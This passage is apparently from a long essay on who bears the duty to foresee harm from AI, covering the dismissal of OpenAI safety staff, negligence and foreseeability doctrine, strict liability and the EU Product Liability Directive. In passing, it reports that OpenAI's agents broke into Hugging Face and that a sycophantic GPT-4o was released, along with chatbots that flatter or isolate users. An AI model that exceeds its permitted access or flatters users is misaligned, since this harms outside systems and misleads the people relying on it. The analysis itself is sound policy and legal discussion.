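Protection from retaliation is also hard to enforce, because outsiders seldom know why somebody lost a job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed plans for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). The timing of her dismissal is consistent with either account.

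A larger dispute followed in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

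The researchers gave their version in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms as they understood them:

- Korbak said he was told that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.
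- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident, the letter says, and told the executive within minutes.

The accounts differ most on whether the rules were clear. Dated copies of the policies and of the researchers' messages would do much to settle this, but neither side has published them. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses and details of unreleased models, and an employee can mishandle them while trying to make AI safer. A company can also enforce a vague rule mainly against people who have become inconvenient.

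The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues have become afraid to do so, though they have just lost their jobs and are not neutral judges of morale. SB 53 would probably not protect an employee for talking to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators would need staff to explain the company's systems and records, and staff who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably share less.

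## Who has the duty to foresee harm

Staff can only report a harm that somebody has noticed, and a company that doesn't look for harms will notice few of them. Whether it should have looked depends on who has a duty of foresight, which is an obligation to try to find out what harm a system may do, both before and while it runs. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for placing this duty on developers, AI experts as a profession, deployers and public institutions. Others doubt that anybody can foresee enough for the duty to be fair.

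Courts usually decide this by foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes an English case from 1837 in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages, and the court rejected his defence that he had followed his own honest judgement. With software, the people at risk may not know enough to give a warning.

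### Harms that may be nobody's fault

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. With an ordinary product, the instructions divide control between maker and user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

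This division doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, then runs into a small child. The parents didn't tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer didn't program it to. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of blame can't close.

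Many deployed systems don't fit this description. The bias in the hospital risk score arose because its designers chose to predict spending, not because of anything the software learned in use. OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, tested it and chose to release it. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for failing to advertise a learning machine's dangers. This is a large concession, because a company has to find out about dangers before it can warn anyone.

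In another footnote, Matthias argues that statistical prediction can't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of learning lifts work almost perfectly guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But for a product with millions of users, statistical knowledge may be enough to justify a precaution. Suppose a home robot could injure someone in 1,000 different ways, and nobody could list them all beforehand. If each had a chance of 1 in 10 million per user per year, then with 10 million users each would cause about one injury a year, for a total of about 1,000. If the injuries were independent, chance would typically move that total by only about 3%, so a company that counted injuries could predict next year's total well without being able to predict any single accident.

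In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described more ordinary reasons why nobody answers for harm done by computers. So many people contribute to a system that each can blame the others. Programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, and people blame the computer as if it had made the decision. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them in their licences. None of these obstacles depends on the system being able to learn, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) likewise argue that responsibility gaps can occur with systems that don't. They distinguish the gap in blame from others, including a gap in "active responsibility", where nobody considers it their job to prevent the harm. A duty to foresee harm is mainly meant to close the gap in active responsibility.

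### Developers and their design choices

Developers are the obvious candidates for this duty, since they usually know most about a system and decide how it works. However, a developer who is sued can argue that nobody could have predicted what such an opaque system would do. Abungu (2026) counters in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that the developer chose to make the system opaque.

Abungu considers it unjust for a company to escape liability because of unpredictability that it engineered. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem, and Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices". For example, the designers of a coffee machine specify that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water and beans come from. The makers of a large neural network specify a goal and let training find the rules for reaching it. This gives better results than a short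 list of rules, but people struggle to understand the resulting system.

Abungu considers three objections:

- Opacity may be inherent in complex systems, whatever developers intend. Abungu answers that building such a system is itself a choice, and that more reflective design could reduce the problem.
- AI companies spend heavily on interpretability research, so they can't be said to ignore the issue. Abungu regards this research as an attempt to repair a problem that the companies created by putting performance first.
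- The whole industry uses the same methods, which suggests that they are reasonable. Courts have held that an entire industry's customs can fall below the required standard of care.

The answer to the first objection is the least convincing. Nobody knows how to write a modern chatbot as a list of readable rules, so a developer may have to choose between releasing an opaque system and releasing nothing. Knowingly taking an uncertain risk can be a good reason to make a company pay for the resulting harm, but it doesn't show that the company could have foreseen that harm.

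### Foreseeing a category or a path

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Anyone who sells a moving robot to families can predict that it may bump into children, but no manufacturer would predict that a robot dog would learn to gallop to save its battery and then hit a child.

In Abungu's main example, an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. The developer could call this an unexpected interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data. The patient's family would call it a scheduling error that delayed urgent treatment, which is much easier to foresee.

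Foreseeability matters at three stages of a US negligence case. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the harm was connected closely enough to the breach to count legally as its result. At the breach stage, juries judge the risk someone took and not only how it turned out. Two people who drive equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

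States differ most at the duty stage. According to Abungu, Oregon's courts in effect presume the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from a similar presumption but allow exceptions for policy reasons. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer there might win before a jury hears any evidence. Abungu wants judges to treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a highly autonomous agent. The developer could still argue at the later stages that it took reasonable care.

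Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a similar proposal for the last of the three stages. Abungu reports that Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough, but sees less need for new law than Weil does. Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with medical malpractice cases, where courts found ways to deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, adds that tort law, which compensates people for wrongs, has already adapted to factories, cars and the internet.

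A broad category of harm can make everything foreseeable, since somebody may get hurt using almost any product. The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that people can't take precautions against harms they can't foresee, so liability for those harms won't make anyone more careful. Abungu accepts part of this but thinks liability might still encourage developers to use more transparent models, and that compensating victims matters in itself. A broad category also seems less unfair if it only gets the case to a jury. The jury can then ask what a careful developer would have done about scheduling errors in general, such as run the agent alongside human schedulers for a few months and compare their decisions.

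Missing records make this harder to judge. Abungu points out that US courts have sometimes moved the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the victim without evidence. In a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw how it happened, partly because there was no lifeguard to witness it, so the court required the owners to prove that their failure to provide one hadn't caused the deaths. A company that chose not to keep logs is in a similar position, although the motel had ignored safety requirements in state law, whereas few laws yet require AI companies to keep logs.

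Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury caused by agents that act with little or no supervision. It would not help applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, and it probably would not help patients who missed extra care because of the hospital score, since the score only ranked them.

### The foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best placed to foresee harm from AI have the least reason to try. Ordinary users can't foresee it because AI makes mistakes that a person would not. For example, Anthropic's Claude stocked an office shop with tungsten cubes when it ran the shop in an experiment, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Chatbots are especially misleading because people tend to assume that anyone who speaks sensibly also thinks sensibly.

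Developers could discover many of these weaknesses through testing, but Rane thinks current incentives discourage them from looking or from sharing what they find. Shavell's model of liability leads to a similar conclusion about firms that courts judge only on what they knew.

Rane's solution is to make ignorance expensive. Courts would presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence of four kinds:

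- published analyses of how the system behaves, including how it fails;
- independent tests on a representative sample of real uses;
- data and code that trustworthy outsiders can check;
- a new review whenever someone wants to use the system for a different purpose.

Courts would also ask whether the developer had removed embarrassing examples from the results. Rane compares this approach to *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself when the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

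The proposal gives companies more reason to look for harms than ordinary negligence law does, but it requires evidence that may not exist before release. OpenAI replayed real conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour and still greatly underestimated one fault, mostly because the replay differed from the live product. A developer could therefore test honestly and still miss a harm. Rane also overstates the industry's secrecy by claiming that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models might go wrong. They do publish such tests, although outsiders often can't check the results and the tests leave out many harms that develop slowly.

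A Florida case against Tesla shows how juries may divide the duty. Tesla argued that a driver using Autopilot should have watched the road and prevented a fatal crash. Rane writes that the jury was not convinced, but in August 2025 it assigned about two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. The jury evidently thought that the driver should have foreseen the danger of looking away, and that Tesla should have foreseen that some drivers would do so.

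### AI experts as a profession

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future, whereas blame concerns what somebody has already done. People can have this duty without having caused the problem. For example, a doctor who is nearby when a stranger collapses has more of a duty to help than other bystanders, because the doctor is better able to help.

AI experts should try to foresee the harm their technology may do, because they understand it best and can change it. This includes harm from systems that work as intended. For instance, a search engine that personalizes results may show more pages against vaccination to someone who already distrusts vaccines. The results fit the person's interests, but public health may suffer. An engineer who knows about such a risk and ignores it without good reason is reckless, and one who should have thought of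 it but didn't is negligent.

A single programmer often writes only a small part of a system and can't foresee how the whole will affect people. Some people therefore argue that the duty to foresee harm belongs to the profession as a group, whose members can pool their knowledge. For example, a professional body could set a minimum testing period for new ranking systems and support members who refuse to release one that hasn't been tested for that long.

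Critics doubt that a loose group can have duties, since it has no mind and can't intend anything. Doctors avoid most of this difficulty because they have shared rules and organisations that can take away their licences. AI developers have codes of ethics, but nobody needs a licence to train a model, so a professional body has little power over people who ignore its code.

This duty might also give AI experts even more influence than they already have. An engineer who reduces the spread of divisive posts has to decide which posts are divisive, and voters never chose the engineer to do so. One answer is to limit the duty to finding harms and telling others about them. For example, in 2021 Twitter published research showing that its ranking amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left in most of the countries studied. Outsiders could then argue about what the company should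 do.

This narrower duty is easier to defend, but it conflicts with the secrecy employers demand. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed is partly about how much staff may tell an outside investigator. If a company can dismiss people for sharing such information, most employees may not have the courage to fulfill a professional duty to share it.

### Deployers

A hospital or employer knows the setting where it uses a system, which the developer may never see. It also decides what staff do with the system's results, and it may hold the records needed to test the system, as the University of Michigan did for Epic's sepsis model.

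*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* argues that the people or companies that deploy autonomous machines should be liable for the wrongs those machines do. Employers are vicariously liable in the same way for their employees' wrongs at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Making deployers liable would help victims. For example, a patient is more likely to know which hospital treated them than which company trained its software.

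One objection is that many deployers can't test what they buy. Michigan had records of 2,552 sepsis cases, while a hypothetical small hospital might have 50 a year. If the model caught a third of those, as it did in Michigan, the hospital could conclude only that the true share was probably between about 20% and 46%. It might need years of data to tell whether a new version was better, and by then the vendor would have changed the software again.

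Small deployers could pool their results or refuse to buy from vendors that don't provide evidence from similar hospitals. They can also ask questions that need no statistics, such as what exactly the score predicts. A hospital that had asked this about the risk score would have learned that it predicted spending.

How much a deployer should do for someone may also depend on whether that person chose to rely on AI. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital uses AI. The driver can roughly weigh the risk, while the patient depends entirely on others to do so. According to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts the duty along with control, making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the person in the car once the car is sufficiently autonomous.

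### Public institutions and Collingridge's dilemma

Some harms appear only when someone combines records from several organisations. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, someone who applies to all ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all of them. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer sees the same 50% rejection rate in both cases and has no reason to suspect that the same people are being rejected by all ten.

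The tool's vendor might notice the pattern if it kept the applicants' details. If the employers used different vendors' tools, trained on similar data, only someone with records from all of them could see it. A public authority can demand such records and compare them with unemployment or illness statistics that no company has. It can also study harms that companies have no commercial reason to investigate.

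Public institutions face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is cheap and easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of the British Royal Commission that considered motor cars early in the twentieth century and worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads.

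Collingridge's book recommends that governments keep decisions easy to correct, so that society can recover from mistakes, rather than wait or rely on better forecasts alone. For example, a regulator could require a company to release a new feed in a few regions first, keep some users on the old version and retain the ability to switch back. This requires less foresight than approving the feed in advance, but someone has to keep measuring its effects.

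A company can replace a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model it has released. The grief over GPT-4o's retirement showed that even a hosted chatbot becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Regulators who wait for clear evidence of dependence will therefore find it harder to act.

Authorities may also lack the staff or political support to act on what they find. The EU requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks, which saves authorities some of this work but lets the companies judge first which harms deserve attention.

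### Whether anyone can foresee enough

Sceptics argue that the most important harms are emergent, meaning that they come from interactions between software, people and institutions, so examining each part separately misses them. Their examples include predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen. Some police forces supplied data that reflected years of discriminatory policing, and others had manipulated their figures to make crime look lower. Officers often received forecasts without instructions on how to use them, so they patrolled the "high-risk" areas inconsistently. Checking the algorithm's code would have revealed almost none of these problems.

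If developers can't predict such effects, a law that punishes only failures of foresight will rarely apply to them. Some of the same sceptics still think teams could foresee much more than they do. They recommend the premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down possible reasons. Members then take turns reading out one reason each until the team has recorded them all. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts and tends to bring up problems with users and organisations that a technical test would miss.

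The evidence for using premortems on AI is thin. Supporters point out that the technique has found similar problems in other projects, but nobody has shown that it would have predicted the failures of predictive policing. What a premortem finds also depends on who takes part. A premortem on the hospital score might have revealed the bias if it had included a nurse who knew how much less care some patients received, while a group made up only of data scientists might have worried mainly about prediction errors.

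Hindsight causes the opposite problem, because a harm can look obvious once it has happened. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. More than half of those who learned that a flood had occurred called the city negligent for not paying. An attempt to correct the bias made no significant difference.

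The same bias can affect judgements about AI. Using spending as a measure of illness now seems careless, but it was common practice when the developer built the hospital score. Abungu notes that courts are supposed to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The experiment suggests that jurors will find this difficult. Dated records would help, particularly a list, made before release, of the harms a company had considered and the size of effect its tests could detect. But such a list would carry the same legal risk as internal research.

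### Liability without foresight

Strict liability avoids much of this argument because it applies regardless of how careful a company was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI with using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. US law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks however careful people are. A neighbour injured by the tiger doesn't have to prove that the owner should have expected the attack.

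*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current US law. Victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, are hard to get. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would also require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have their own reason to investigate what a model might do, because they would have to pay for accidents.

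Weil and other lawyers disagree about how much to rely on these rules. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives tort law the leading role because it makes companies bear the costs of the risks they create. A company facing strict liability can use its own knowledge to decide which precautions are worthwhile, whereas regulators would have to know what to forbid.

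Strict liability doesn't remove foreseeability completely. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to compensate a mink farmer whose animals had killed their young after nearby blasting frightened them. Strict liability for explosives covered the kinds of harm that make explosives dangerous, such as flying rock, and the court didn't think the mink's reaction was one of them. A court could similarly decide that strict liability for an advanced AI model covers a cyberattack but not a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. This is one reason Weil wants courts to define foreseeable risks broadly.

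Another problem, according to Herbosch, is that many of AI's benefits go to people other than the company that pays for its mistakes. Suppose a diagnostic tool saves 100 lives a year and causes 5 deaths through errors. The developer receives a modest fee for each scan but must pay full compensation for the 5 deaths. It might withdraw the tool even though patients are much better off with it. Charging more might solve this for a hospital product, but would be harder for a free one.

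Victims must still prove that the system caused their injury, which few can do when a harm is slight and widespread. Compensation also doesn't explain how the harm happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that a narrow focus on liability overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility, including the duty to answer for what one has done. A company that settles every claim quickly and privately may pay for all the harm it does without anyone outside learning how to prevent it.

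### How the law now divides the duty

Existing law combines these approaches. Foresight matters in each of the main ways to get compensation, but the rules differ in who has to prove what.

| Rule | What the victim has to show about foresight | How a company can still use ignorance as a defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US negligence | A reasonable company would have anticipated that kind of harm and taken precautions | Reasonable care would not have revealed the danger |
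| US product liability for poor design or warnings | In most states, that the risk was foreseeable | Reasonable testing would not have revealed the risk |
| US strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Nothing about the company's care | The harm was not of the kind that makes the activity dangerous |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

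The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release.

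The Directive also addresses opacity. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. If technical complexity still makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

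A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and EU countries may exclude it for certain kinds of product. In a 1997 ruling on the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice said that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the producer knew or what its industry usually did, so a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't look for the defect.

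For software, the relevant period can continue after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. A chatbot company that launches a product in January and learns of a danger in March can't defend itself in June by saying that the danger was unknown at launch. The law is less clear if only the company could have discovered the fault, by running a year-long experiment on its own users. Courts will have to decide whether knowledge counts as accessible when nobody has yet produced it.

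The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify by themselves, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool would need to bring a claim under another law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

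American courts have long expected manufacturers to investigate their own products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which involved a worker who became ill after handling asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert. The manufacturer must keep up with research and test its product, and it must test more when the danger is greater. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many courts follow, wrote in 1998 that a seller should know whatever reasonable testing would reveal. In many states, however, victims can't sue over a failure to test alone. They have to show that the failure led to a dangerous design or an inadequate warning.

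Some US states also require a seller to warn people about dangers discovered after the sale. Under the Institute's version of the rule, this applies if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and reach the people in danger, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about it. The warning must also be useful enough to justify its cost. A chatbot company would easily meet the condition about reaching people because it can message every account. The developer of the hospital score didn't know who the patients were, so it would have had to warn the hospitals.

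The Institute didn't think that most sellers had to monitor their products constantly after sale, because the burden was usually too great. Its main exception was prescription drugs and medical devices, whose makers have a continuing duty to test and monitor. That reasoning is much weaker for a company whose software sends records back every day than for one that sells a ladder and never sees it again. A court could decide that the software company should have known what was in its own logs.

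US courts are still deciding when AI counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions in its conversations. This distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots that flatter or isolate their users, because the chatbot's words cause the harm but may result from how the company trained the model.
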